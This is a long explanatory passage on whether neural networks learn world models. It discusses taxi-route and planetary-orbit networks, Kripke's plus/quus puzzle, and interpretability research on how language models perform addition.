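The illegal turns arise because the network sometimes mistakes one intersection for another. It stores more than 4,500 intersection patterns in a space too small to keep them separate, so they overlap. If the signal for the true position is weak, the pattern for another intersection can become stronger, and the network then favours turns that are legal there. Often this doesn't produce an illegal turn, because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar patterns. Members of the original team had been more critical of this kind of grouping in a later study that also covered planetary orbits.

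The trips that Vafa and colleagues used to draw their maps were unusually hard in this respect. The origins and destinations were typically 32 moves apart, compared with nine in training. More than half of the illegal turns happened when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and still had at least 20 to go, which is the case in only 0.1% of the training data.

A network can score low on the same-state test because the continuation is difficult, even if it has recognised that the two histories end at the same place. In 94 pairs of routes that failed the test, Beckmann and colleagues could read the same, correct intersection from the network's activity after both histories. When they kept the routes fixed and moved the destination further away, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17. The score can also be misleadingly high. Early in its training, another network scored 0.40 although fewer than 2% of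 its rides stayed on real streets.

When the researchers reinforced the correct position after every turn, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, but the same-state score rose only from 0.52 to 0.69. Either the correction was imperfect or losing its place is not the only cause of the network's failures.

### Better training and better data

If the random-walk network has a good map but tracks its position unreliably, more training should help. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained a smaller network on the same random walks for six passes through the data instead of one. It scored 0.65 on the same-state test, and 85% of its routes were valid when random turns replaced 75% of its choices. Another network, also trained to predict its own next internal state, reached 0.71 and 95%. Beckmann and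 colleagues ran the original study's code on the two networks and got same-state scores of only 0.52 and 0.56, so small differences between implementations affect the score about as much as the new training method does. However, they confirmed that both networks lose track of their position less often than the original.

The original study's conclusion does hold for the networks trained on shortest paths. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 13% of the intersections in one and 17% in the other, and their probes for where streets lead were right 24% and 12% of the time. The original study's probe had read the current intersection from these networks with over 90% accuracy. But editing the position changed the next turn as predicted in only about 30% of cases, compared with more than 80% for networks trained on random walks. This is another example of a probe finding information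 that a network makes little use of. These networks do have the compass, which is nearly as accurate as the random-walk network's.

In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) tried to improve a shortest-path network by training it to predict up to eight tokens ahead and to keep those predictions consistent with its later internal states. Its same-state score rose from 0.108 to 0.143, and more than 99% of its routes had already been valid. The new method improved the network's map far less than training on random walks had, presumably because shortest paths contain so little evidence about the turns that nobody should take.

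### From a bad map to no understanding

MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024) announced the taxi study with a headline about understanding of "the world", but the experiments support a narrower claim. Inferring an incoherent map from incoherent routes was sound for the shortest-path networks but a mistake for the random-walk network. Even for the shortest-path networks, it remains open whether a system with such a poor map could still understand the city.

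An inaccurate map doesn't by itself show a lack of understanding, because people's mental maps are inaccurate too. In a 1978 experiment, the psychologists Albert Stevens and Patty Coupe found that people tended to place Reno, Nevada, north-east of San Diego, when it is north-west. The participants seem to have reasoned that Reno must be further east because Nevada is east of California. A map drawn from such answers would put cities in impossible positions, but it would be odd to conclude that the participants had no understanding of American geography.

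Maps can also be wrong in ways that don't matter for their purpose. The London Underground map distorts distances and directions, but passengers can find their way with it because it shows the connections correctly. The shortest-path network might seem to have a map of this kind, since it finds the best route on nearly all ordinary trips. Psychologists have credited animals with inner maps on less evidence. In 1948, as *Agentic Large Language Models* recounts, Edward Tolman argued that rats form cognitive maps because they could take shortcuts they had never walked through a maze they had learned. The shortest-path network also finds routes it has never followed.

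The comparison with the Underground map fails when a line closes. A passenger can use the same map to plan another journey, because it shows connections that the original journey didn't need. The shortest-path network performs worse when even a few of its turns are replaced, so what it has learned depends on following the routes it would have produced itself. People with distorted maps can usually get around a closed road, though they can look at street signs, whereas the network has to keep track of its turns. But the random-walk network has no street signs either, and 97% of its routes were still valid when random turns replaced half of its own.

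## Predicting planetary orbits with and without the law of gravity

The taxi networks were tested on the task they had learned, giving directions, even when random turns took them off their routes. Some of the same researchers then asked whether a network can use what it has learned for a different task. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network that predicted the positions of planets almost perfectly. When they adapted it to predict the forces on the planets, its predictions did not follow the law of gravity.

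### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's force

In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. A line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, so the planet moves faster when it is closer to the Sun. An astronomer with enough of a planet's past positions can fit an ellipse to them and predict where the planet will be. Kepler's laws predict orbits very well, but they don't explain why planets follow ellipses, and they don't apply to a falling stone.

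Later that century, Isaac Newton proposed that any two bodies attract each other with a force

*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. At twice the distance, the force is a quarter as strong. Together with Newton's laws of motion, this formula yields Kepler's ellipses. It also gives the force on a planet at each moment, the path of a stone, and the small disturbances that planets cause in one another's orbits.

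For a single planet and its star, Kepler's laws and Newton's give the same positions, so accurate predictions can't show which of them a network has learned, if either. The difference appears on other tasks. In a thread about the study, Vafa described behaviour on new tasks as "what separates Newton's laws from Kepler's predictions".

### Inferring a model from how it extrapolates

A walker starts at the left end of a line of five positions, where R means a step right and L a step left. The walker is at position 2 after "R" and also after "R R L". A researcher gives each position an arbitrary label, shows a network that the label for "R" is 1, and tests it on "R R L". A network that keeps track of the position should output 1, but one that relies on the last symbol might not.

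Examples alone don't determine what to predict in new cases. According to the no-free-lunch theorem, no learning method does better than any other on average across all the rules that could have produced the examples. A method that does well in practice must therefore favour some rules over others, a preference called its inductive bias. Vafa and colleagues reason that a network with a world model should favour rules that depend only on the state of the world it models.

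To test this, they fine-tuned each network 100 times from the same starting point, each time training it further on 100 examples with new random labels. As in the taxi study, one score measures whether the network treats histories alike when they lead to the same state, and the other measures whether it tells different states apart. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than guessing. The method only requires researchers to know whether two states are the same, so they don't have to choose between labels such as "black or white" and "mine or yours", the choice that made the first probes of Othello-GPT misleading.

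### Accurate orbits and strange forces

The orbit network was a transformer, the standard design for language models, with 109 million weights. The researchers trained it on ten million simulated solar systems, each a list of the positions of a star and up to ten planets at regular intervals. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins so that the network could predict positions the way a language model predicts words. In new solar systems, its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from repeating the planet's last position. A hundred steps ahead, it was still about 1,000 times smaller.

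Planets have no finite list of states, so the researchers adapted their method by fine-tuning the network on simple quantities they calculated from positions, speeds and masses. The network often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in similar ones.

They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet in our own solar system, giving it the right answer at 1% of the points, and its predictions elsewhere were poor. In a larger test, they fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems and had a program search for a short formula that matched its predictions. Five random samples of the predictions gave five different formulas. One was

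*F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19 *m*₁)),

and another was *F* ∝ sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁). Three of the five leave out the distance entirely.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network extrapolates as if it constructed a different law for each sample. But all five samples came from the same test set, and the same network made all the predictions. More likely, no short formula fits its predictions, so the search returns a different bad fit each time. This is still a failure of the network, since the search found Newton's law in all five samples when the predictions came from a comparison program that received the true state of each system.

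That program had the advantage of being given the masses. A planet much lighter than its star follows nearly the same path whatever its mass, just as heavy and light stones fall together. So you can't work out the planet's mass from its path, yet the force on it is proportional to that mass. The researchers did give the network two correct forces for each test system. This is enough in principle, but the network would have had to store a separate constant for each of a thousand systems.

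The missing masses can't explain the whole failure. In the test on our own solar system, the researchers scaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1, which makes the planet's mass irrelevant. In another test, they used pairs of bodies with similar masses, which can be inferred from their paths because both bodies move. The search then returned *m*₁/e*ʳ*, which gets weaker with distance, as gravity does, but is not Newton's law.

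### A line, a board game and language models

On the line of five positions, the step each network rated most likely was always legal. After fine-tuning on random labels, the transformer scored only 0.48 for treating inputs with the same state alike and 0.68 for distinguishing inputs with different states. An LSTM, an older design that updates a running summary after each symbol, scored 0.78 and 0.92. All the designs scored higher on shorter lines.

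In Othello, the transformer's preferred move was legal 99.9% of the time, and its two scores were 0.70 and 0.62. An untrained transformer, fine-tuned in the same way, scored 0.71 and 0.84. The researchers also fine-tuned both networks on ordinary questions about the board. When the question was which colour had more discs, the trained network was right 95.6% of the time and the untrained one 75.4%. This suggests that training on 20 million games had taught the network something about the board that it could use elsewhere, although the two scores, taken at face value, mean that it had not.

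The random labels may explain the discrepancy. Two boards that differ by only a few discs get unrelated labels, and a network that represents both boards correctly may still predict similar labels for them. This would lower its score for telling states apart, but wouldn't explain different answers for the same board.

Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks group boards by their legal moves. Different boards got more similar predictions if they allowed the same moves. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to report the whole board, it often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves. The taxi network similarly had overlapping patterns for intersections with the same legal turns. This grouping doesn't hurt the choice of a legal move, but it can lose information about discs that is needed to count them.

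The researchers also tested three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model a planet's position at 450 times and the strength of the force at ten of those times, without saying that these ten numbers were forces. Anyone who suspects an inverse-square law can easily calculate the other 440. In the paper's example, the force is 2.908 × 10⁻⁵ when the planet is at (−26.06, −7.01) and the sun is at (0, 0). The squared distance between them is 728.3, and multiplying it by the force gives 0.0212. Dividing 0.0212 by the squared distance at any other point gives the force there, such as 3.23 × 10⁻⁵ at (−20.28, −15.66). Most of the models' answers were poor, although the law of gravity appears in many texts of the kind that developers train them on.

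In an informal trial described in *Can LLMs accelerate science?*, Panchekha disguised simulated observations of a sun and a Mars-like planet as readings from an electronic circuit. ChatGPT Pro worked out, much as Copernicus had, that two combined circular motions nearly fitted the data, but it did not get as far as Kepler's ellipses.

More recent tests use invented laws, which a model can't just remember. In *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026), 11 models ran experiments in 22 simulated worlds with altered forces. The strongest models found the law in about half of the worlds, and the model that predicted most accurately did not give the best explanations. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models in 14 scenes with one altered law each, without hinting that anything was unusual. GPT-6-Astra identified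 the law and supported it with experiments in 16.7% of runs, while 11 other models never did. When the researchers told it to look for a law and gave it a clue, its success rate rose to 28.6%.

These newer tests measure whether a model can discover a law through experiments and written reasoning. A model could do this well even if a network trained to predict orbits never develops an internal law of gravity.

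### Positions as unrelated symbols

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) blamed the original failure on the network's design, starting with the bins. Like the squares in Othello-GPT, each bin was a separate token that started as a random list of numbers, so the network had to learn from examples that bins 3,500 and 3,501 were neighbours.

Liu and colleagues looked for a weighted sum of the numbers representing each token that would give the token's true coordinate. In the original trained network, the best fit scored about 0.86, where 1 is perfect. A circular orbit appeared as four blurred clusters on the map they recovered. In a simpler experiment with waves, doubling the number of bins multiplied the shortfall from a perfect fit by about 2.5, and doubling the training data divided it by about 2.2.

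They argue that a network without a good map of space can't compute distances, and therefore can't compute forces. This is too strong, because the original network could hardly have predicted positions so precisely without information about where the bins were. Its later layers might correct the map, or it might store the map in a form that no weighted sum can recover. But the way positions were coded did make the network's task harder.

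One remedy is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers, though Vafa and colleagues had found that this worked less well than bins. Liu and colleagues found that small errors built up when the network used its own predictions as input, until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. They solved this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to handle slightly wrong inputs. With a suitable amount of noise, networks using coordinates predicted orbits better than networks using bins, whatever the amount of training data.

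These networks still did not necessarily learn Newton's law. When a network could use 100 past positions, simple probes recovered the dimensions and orientation of the ellipse from the network's activity with a fit of about 0.998, but the force with a fit of only about 0.9. When it could use only the last two positions, the fit was about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse. Liu and colleagues call the first network Keplerian and the second Newtonian.

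### Why two positions are enough

Under Newton's laws, a planet's acceleration depends only on where it is now, provided the star stays still. The last two positions also show roughly how fast the planet is moving and in which direction. For a short time step *h*,

next ≈ 2 × current − previous + acceleration × *h*².

The terms before the acceleration repeat the last step in a straight line, and the acceleration bends the path towards the star.

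Liu and colleagues chose units in which *GM* = 1, where *M* is the mass of the star, and used a time step of 0.2. Suppose the star is at (0, 0), the planet's previous position was (0.98, −0.2) and its current position is (1, 0). Moving in a straight line would take it to

2 × (1, 0) − (0.98, −0.2) = (1.02, 0.2).

The planet is at a distance of 1, so its acceleration is *GM*/*r*² = 1 towards the star, or (−1, 0). Multiplying by 0.2² gives (−0.04, 0), so the next position is (0.98, 0.2). On an exactly circular orbit, the next position would be about (0.980, 0.199).

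Liu and colleagues gave their network an easier problem than Vafa and colleagues did, as well as a better design. Two positions are enough only because every star in their dataset pulls equally hard. Vafa and colleagues used stars of many different masses, so their network would have needed at least one more position to calculate how hard a star was pulling. Liu and colleagues also used only one length of time step, while Vafa and colleagues used two.

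The same equation is a reason for caution about the probes. Rearranging it gives

acceleration ≈ (next − 2 × current + previous) / *h*².

The horizontal and vertical parts of the force are therefore nearly weighted sums of three positions. A simple probe also computes a weighted sum, so it could obtain these parts from any network that predicts the next position and still holds the last two, even if the network never computes a force. The probe could not obtain the strength of the force this way, but it fit the strength just as well as the parts. The Newtonian network probably computes something like a force, but the evidence comes only from probes, not from interventions.

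### Force in the original design

*The Observer Effect in World Models* (Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) repeated the original experiment and attributed its result to the fine-tuning instead. The researchers trained a simple probe on one of the network's deeper layers, leaving the network unchanged. In solar systems unlike those in its training data, the probe's predictions correlated at 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.45 for a simple probe given only the raw positions. When they fine-tuned the whole network to predict the force, the correlation was only 0.05.

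Internò and colleagues think that testing the model by fine-tuning it destroyed the knowledge the test was supposed to measure. Fine-tuning altered the deeper layers so much that the planet's speed and its distance from the star became harder to read there. They think the narrow fine-tuning dataset, in which every star had the same mass, encouraged shortcuts that failed elsewhere.

This doesn't quite refute the original study, because Vafa and colleagues asked how a network behaves when people adapt it to a new task. The probe shows that the network held usable information about the force, though with an average error of about 25%. Fine-tuning shows that the network did not use this information well when it learned the new task. In Ryle's terms, it had stored the information where it was not available. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) makes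 the general point that different tests for a world model can lead to different conclusions.

### What the designers supplied

A single success shows that a network trained to predict sequences can learn a given structure, but a failure shows only that a particular design did not learn it from particular data. The orbit data also did not require the network to learn Newton's account of forces rather than Kepler's account of orbits. Vafa and colleagues left out the planets' pull on one another and calculated each orbit by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's position on its ellipse at any time.

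Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, kept the original method of predicting positions as tokens and improved the results. They also trained one network to predict each planet's angular momentum. Its average squared error in forecasting orbits was 0.14, compared with 1.08 without this extra task, although the results without it varied greatly between training runs.

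Another network used positions relative to the star and learned to predict how its own internal activity for each planet would change. After fine-tuning on a few known forces, it predicted the directions of other forces. On a scale where 1 means the predicted and true directions are the same and 0 means they are at right angles, its average score was 0.54, compared with 0.34 for the plain network. Better training helps a network that predicts tokens, but this one's predictions were still far from Newton's law.

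Systems that don't predict tokens can also succeed at a task without an accurate model of the world. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, tested three systems that learn an internal model for control, using simple tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart. Some earned high rewards even though their internal forecasts went wrong within a few steps.

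The improvements to the orbit network also raise the question of whether the physics came from the network or from the researchers. Angular momentum stays constant along an orbit, which is the modern form of Kepler's law of equal areas. Christou and colleagues calculated it from speeds and masses that the network never received as input. Lemos and others, whose work Vafa and colleagues cite, recovered the law of gravity in 2023 with a network that had Newton's laws of motion built in.

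Liu and colleagues supplied less. By limiting a network to two positions, they built in the assumption that the more distant past doesn't matter, which is a large part of the difference between Newton's account and Kepler's. The network still had to learn from the orbits which direction the force acts in and how it weakens with distance. The limit didn't strictly rule out Kepler's method, because two positions and a known star are enough to determine the whole ellipse. But the researchers had to know about forces before they could probe for them, as they acknowledge.

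### Deep for which questions?

Both networks had learned to predict orbits, but the Keplerian network did so more accurately over long periods, which Liu and colleagues attribute to its being less sensitive to noise. Both captured something real, since planets do move in ellipses and stars do pull on them. In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, an essay about the study, Liu concludes that "world models are not unique". When a network has only one task, several models of the world may work equally well, just as people can predict where a ball will land without knowing Newton's laws.

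So calling Newton's account deeper means that it can answer other questions, such as Mitchell's question about what would happen if the star were 5% heavier. In the example above, the acceleration would become (−1.05, 0) and the next position (0.978, 0.2). An ellipse fitted to the planet's past positions can't provide this answer. Liu points out that the geometric approach also fails for chaotic motion, to which Newton's laws still apply.

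By this standard, even the Newtonian network is not very deep. Every star in its training data pulled equally hard at a given distance, and it never received a mass as input, so it couldn't answer the question about the heavier star either. It had learned how a star's pull varies with distance, but not how it depends on mass. Liu and colleagues speculate that networks with Newtonian models will do better in situations far from their training data.

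Depth is partly objective, though. Newton's laws predict orbits, as Kepler's do, but they also predict many things that Kepler's don't, such as the path of a falling stone. Relativity is deeper than Newton's laws in the same sense, because its predictions are nearly the same at low speeds and more accurate near the speed of light. We can rank two models this way only if one covers everything the other does. If each is better for some questions, as may be true of Liu's two networks, neither is deeper overall.

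The Keplerian network works just as well for an astronomer who only wants to know where to point a telescope. The choice of network matters more to scientists who want to apply it to problems outside its training. According to MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, people already use predictive systems to study chemical compounds that nobody has made. Vafa told MIT that even for basic mechanics "there seems to be a long way to go".

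## How language models add numbers

Kepler's laws and Newton's give the same positions for a single planet, so we can tell them apart only by asking other questions. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the American philosopher Saul Kripke described a case in which no further question seems to help. The case, drawn from Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work, is about adding two numbers. Researchers have since examined the inner workings of several networks that add, so we can ask whether looking inside a system shows which rule it follows.

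### Plus and quus

Imagine that you have never added numbers as large as 57. Somebody asks you for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. A sceptic replies that you should have said 5, because by "plus" you have always meant another function, which Kripke calls "quus":

*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y* if *x* and *y* are both below 57, and 5 otherwise.

The sceptic agrees that 68 plus 57 is 125, and doubts only that you meant addition in the past. Every answer you have ever given fits both addition and the alternative function. The number 57 is just an example. Everyone has dealt with only finitely many numbers, so some function always matches addition on those numbers and differs on others.

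The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) stresses that the sceptic allows you a perfect memory and complete knowledge of your own mind. The worry is that even then, nothing about you seems to make it true that you meant plus.

Saying that you learned a method, rather than a list of sums, doesn't settle which rule you were following. Suppose your method for adding two numbers is to count out two heaps of marbles, push them together and count the result. Your past counting also fits "quounting", which gives the same results as counting until one of the heaps reaches 57 marbles. Each new rule that you cite needs an interpretation of its own. This regress is about what the chosen rule requires, while Gilbert Ryle's was about how a person chooses the right rule to apply.

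A better answer appeals to your dispositions. You were disposed to say 125 before anybody asked, just as a glass is fragile before anybody drops it. Kripke has three objections:

- Your dispositions are finite. Some numbers are too long to read in a lifetime, and you have no disposition to add them, so the sceptic can define a function that differs from addition only there.
- People can be disposed to make mistakes. Someone who always forgets to carry will say that 19 + 19 is 28. If her dispositions fix what she means, she means a function for which 28 is the right answer, and she has made no mistake.
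- A disposition determines what you *will* say, while meaning plus determines what you *should* say.

### Replies to the sceptic

Simon Blackburn, a British philosopher, answers the first objection by pointing out that ordinary dispositions also cover indefinitely many situations. A glass is disposed to break on a planet orbiting Alpha Centauri, though it would decay long before it got there. Paul Boghossian objects that the glass could be the same glass on Alpha Centauri, whereas a person who could add the longest numbers might need a brain the size of the universe. She would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess with a brain like that, but nobody thinks this gives her the potential to be world champion.

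Jared Warren, who concentrates on mistakes, argues that you mean plus if you reliably give the sum in normal situations, when you are sober, rested and free of interference, and if your proportion of wrong answers tends towards zero as you do more sums. The Stanford article replies that this also fits a person who means some quus-like function but keeps giving the sum by mistake. That reply assumes that a healthy, rested person could mean quus while always giving the sum, which someone who explains meaning by dispositions will deny. Warren's account does less well with the person who never carries, because she still gets sums wrong when she is sober and rested.

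David Lewis accepted the naive response that adding means going on in the same way when the numbers get large, that quadding means doing something different, and that nothing in you amounts to an intention to change. To support this, he held that some properties are objectively more natural than others. Boghossian doubts that the kind of naturalness used to sort physical properties can also sort mathematical functions. Critics add that people know what they mean by "plus" without first working out which theory of their behaviour is simplest.

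Some philosophers reject the demand for an explanation. John McDowell argues that the regress starts only if understanding a rule always involves interpreting it, which he denies. Kripke considered the related idea that meaning addition is a basic state, which nothing else explains, but objected that this leaves it mysterious how a state of a finite mind could settle infinitely many sums. His own proposal, made on Wittgenstein's behalf, is that we may say Jones means addition if his answers agree with ours often enough, and if his wrong answers look like slips in our procedure rather than wild answers such as 5.

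### Would it help to open the machine?

The sceptic's argument is also meant to cover adding machines, even though anyone can inspect their parts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* includes machines among at least ten kinds of fact that the sceptic considers and rejects. *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules* (2011) bases the argument on the fact that real machines break down. Suppose a melted wire makes a calculator show 5 for 68 + 57. We call that a fault because we take the calculator to be an adder. If it were a quadder, the melted wire would be part of its normal operation. We have to idealise the machine's behaviour to say which function it computes, and we can't do this without already knowing the function.

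Stabler (1987) replied in *Kripke on functionalism and automata* that the usual definition of what makes a machine compute one function rather than another lets us escape the circle. Even if Kripke is right about functions that cover infinitely many numbers, he has not shown that inspection is useless. A working calculator that computed quus would need a part that responds when a number reaches 57. Someone who checks the circuit and finds no such part has good reason to rule out quus, though not every other function that differs from addition. An engineer can then test Lewis's remark that nothing in you would produce a change at 57.

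### A clock with 113 hours

The best-understood adding network does modular addition, in which numbers start again after reaching a limit, as hours do on a clock, where five hours after nine is two. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, used a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112. Their network was a one-layer transformer that received each number as an unrelated symbol.

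The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, going through these examples 40,000 times. It soon answered all the training examples correctly but did badly on the other pairs. After about 10,000 passes, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late jump "grokking". In these experiments, it happened only with measures against overfitting, such as weight decay, which steadily pushes a network's weights towards zero and so makes it harder for the network to keep a large stock of memorised answers.

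The method that the network ended up with is easiest to follow on a twelve-hour clock. To add 9 and 5:

1. Turn each number into an angle. Nine o'clock is 270° from the top and five o'clock is 150°.
2. Combine the two turns. The total is 420°, which is one full circle and another 60°.
3. Compare the result with each possible answer by taking the cosine of the angle between them. Two o'clock is at 60°, so it scores 1. One and three o'clock score 0.87, and eight o'clock, on the opposite side, scores −1.

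The network doesn't store angles as such. It stores the cosine and sine of each angle and combines them using a formula from school trigonometry:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β.

For 270° and 150°, this gives 0 × (−0.866) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, which is the cosine of 60°.

On a dial with 113 hours, neighbouring numbers are only about 3° apart, so with a single hand the wrong answer next to the right one would score 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. The network separates them by using five hands that turn at different speeds. One of them moves 14 places for each step of one, which puts neighbours almost 45° apart. If all five hands count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the numbers on either side of it score about −2.

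The network did no better than chance when Nanda and colleagues removed the five speeds from its activity, and slightly better than before when they removed all the others. They also used the five speeds to track how the method developed during training. The network first memorised answers. It then built up the circular method, which is general, while its answers to unseen pairs were still poor. Those answers improved sharply only when weight decay removed the memorised ones.

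Networks that learn this task don't all use the same circuits. Researchers found a variant of the clock method that they named "Pizza". *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that changing the training settings is enough to produce different circuits, but argues that a single abstract algorithm describes them all. So even for a network this small, the answer to which method it uses can depend on whether we describe its particular circuit or what the different circuits have in common.

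### Taking 68 from 226 with many small rules

Language models learn arithmetic incidentally, from ordinary text. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examines how Meta's Llama 3 8B answers prompts such as "226 − 68 =". The model represents every whole number up to 1,000 as one token, so it has no separate digits to line up in columns.

Nikankin and colleagues could reproduce most of the model's performance on an operation with only about 200 neurons in each of the 16 later layers, roughly 1.5% of the neurons there. They then compared the arithmetic problems that activate each neuron with a list of simple patterns, and matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) gives the main types: neurons that respond to a range of values, a remainder after division, a pattern of digits or two identical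 numbers, and neurons that promote a small set of answers to divisions. Nikankin and colleagues concluded that the model uses "a bag of heuristics".

One neuron responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, this leaves 31 candidates. Suppose that a second neuron raises the scores of even numbers, a third raises those of numbers that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 5, and a fourth raises those of numbers between 140 and 160. Only 158, 168 and 178 fit the first three rules, and only 158 fits all four. No neuron has to do the subtraction alone, and their order doesn't matter, because each adds a little to the scores and the number with the highest total becomes the answer.

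The researchers also silenced the neurons of one type at a time. Accuracy on sums that fitted that type's pattern fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and it fell less on other sums. When the model answered wrongly, it usually had plenty of relevant neurons, but they supported the right answer too weakly.

Pythia's developers have published copies of the model from different stages of training, and these copies showed nothing like grokking. The rules accumulated gradually, and they explained most of the model's success from the earliest copy that could do arithmetic onward. The 91% count is less firm than it looks, because a neuron counted as a match if at least 60% of its activity overlapped with a pattern from a list that people had drawn up.

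### Six plus eight on three circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied two of the same models and Llama 3.1 8B, a slightly later version of the third, and reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They gave the models all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and Llama 3.1 got 98.0% right. In all three models, they found that the activity for a number follows a helix, a curve that circles while moving along a line. The circles repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. To add, the models combine the positions of two numbers into the position of their sum, much as the small network did on its clock.

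The helix describes a position with only nine numbers, compared with thousands for the full activity. The researchers gave the model GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced its activity for that number with activity for the right one. The real activity raised the right answer's score by 8.34 at the best layer, and activity rebuilt from the helix raised it by 7.21. The helix did less well on some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, so it may be only part of how the model represents numbers.

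In May 2026, researchers at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks, reported where Llama 3.1 does its adding. Their plain-language account, Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, works through 6 + 8. Each circle handles a small sum of its own:

| Circle | 6 becomes | 8 becomes | Their sum on the circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
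| 10 | 6 | 8 | 4 |

The answer therefore ends in 4. Larger circles, which repeat every 20, 50 and 100 numbers, distinguish 14 from other numbers ending in 4, such as 24 and 34.

The circle of 100 could in principle do this alone, but neighbouring numbers on it are less than 4° apart, whereas the circle of 2 puts odd numbers opposite even ones. When the researchers silenced just the two neurons that handle odd and even, the model gave less probability to the right answer and more to the numbers next to it.

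*Arithmetic in the Wild*, the full study by Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), shows that the model uses the same machinery for calendars. When asked which month comes six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February. Its activity also contains a circle of twelve months, but the circle is absent from the place where the model combines the two numbers. A probe that found the circle would therefore have wrongly suggested that the model counts round it.

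To test this, the researchers copied the relevant activity from the question about August into an ordinary sum. The model then tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114, and never a month. The researchers also copied activity from questions the model had got wrong, such as which month comes twenty months after October. In 63% of these cases the copied activity produced the correct total (30 for the October question), so the model had added correctly but failed to convert the total into a month.

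In the key layer, addition depends mainly on 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer's total. When Feucht and colleagues silenced them, accuracy on ordinary sums fell from 95% to 24%. When they silenced all the layer's other neurons instead, it fell only to 86%. The 28 also include every neuron that mattered for calculations with months, days or hours, except one used for times of day. To decide whether a speaker knows a word, Evans proposed looking for a single cause behind many sentences. This group of neurons comes close to being such a cause for many kinds of sum.

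The researchers could also change the month in the model's answer by rotating the circles to a new total, but they had to enlarge the circles to about ten times their natural size. Goodfire admits that its account is therefore incomplete.

### One mechanism or two?

"Bag of heuristics" and "addition module" could describe the same neurons. A neuron whose activity rises and falls with the circle of 10 and is strongest for sums ending in 8 would count as a rule about remainders on Nikankin and colleagues' list. So would the neurons that Feucht and colleagues found for odd and even numbers, since these track the remainder after division by 2. One study describes what makes a neuron respond, and the other describes how the responses fit together.

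The two descriptions make different predictions, however. If the model adds using circles, turning several of them to 6 should make it answer June, and the neurons it uses for sums should also serve for weekdays. Experiments largely confirm these predictions, which a bag of unrelated rules would give no reason to expect. It was unclear whether any short description could generate all of Othello-GPT's local rules. Here, six circles and one trigonometric formula generate most of the rules, which is a good reason to call the collection an algorithm that runs in parallel.

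For small sums in Llama 3.1, then, the module is the better description, and Nikankin and colleagues concluded too quickly that there is no algorithm. Their conclusion may still hold elsewhere. They studied all four operations, with numbers up to 1,000, and about 45% of the important neurons for each operation mattered only for that one. The largest circle that Feucht and colleagues could reliably find repeats every 100 numbers. A neuron on that circle that responded to results from 150 to 180 would also respond to results from 50 to 80, so something else must explain a neuron that responds only to the higher range.

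Another doubt comes from *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), which calls the carry an essential part of addition and questions whether the model relies on circuits described without one. This is a fair challenge for long numbers but not for short ones, because a carry is needed only when adding one column at a time. A model that reads 36 as a single token can find the sum's position on a circle of 100 directly.

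### Slips in long sums

Adding numbers that are too long for one token does require something like a carry. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) examined sums of several numbers and found that a model's activity for each digit of the answer fell into groups according to the amount carried from the column to its right.

Models also make mistakes when carrying. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested leading models of 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and all of them did poorly as the numbers got longer. Two kinds of mistake made up between 63% and 92% of these three models' errors. In one, the model shifted a number so that its digits didn't line up with the other number's. In the other, it misjudged a borderline carry, for example by carrying from a column that added up to 9.

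The borderline errors look like independent slips. If a model has a chance *p* of getting each borderline carry wrong, then it gets all *n* of them right with probability

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

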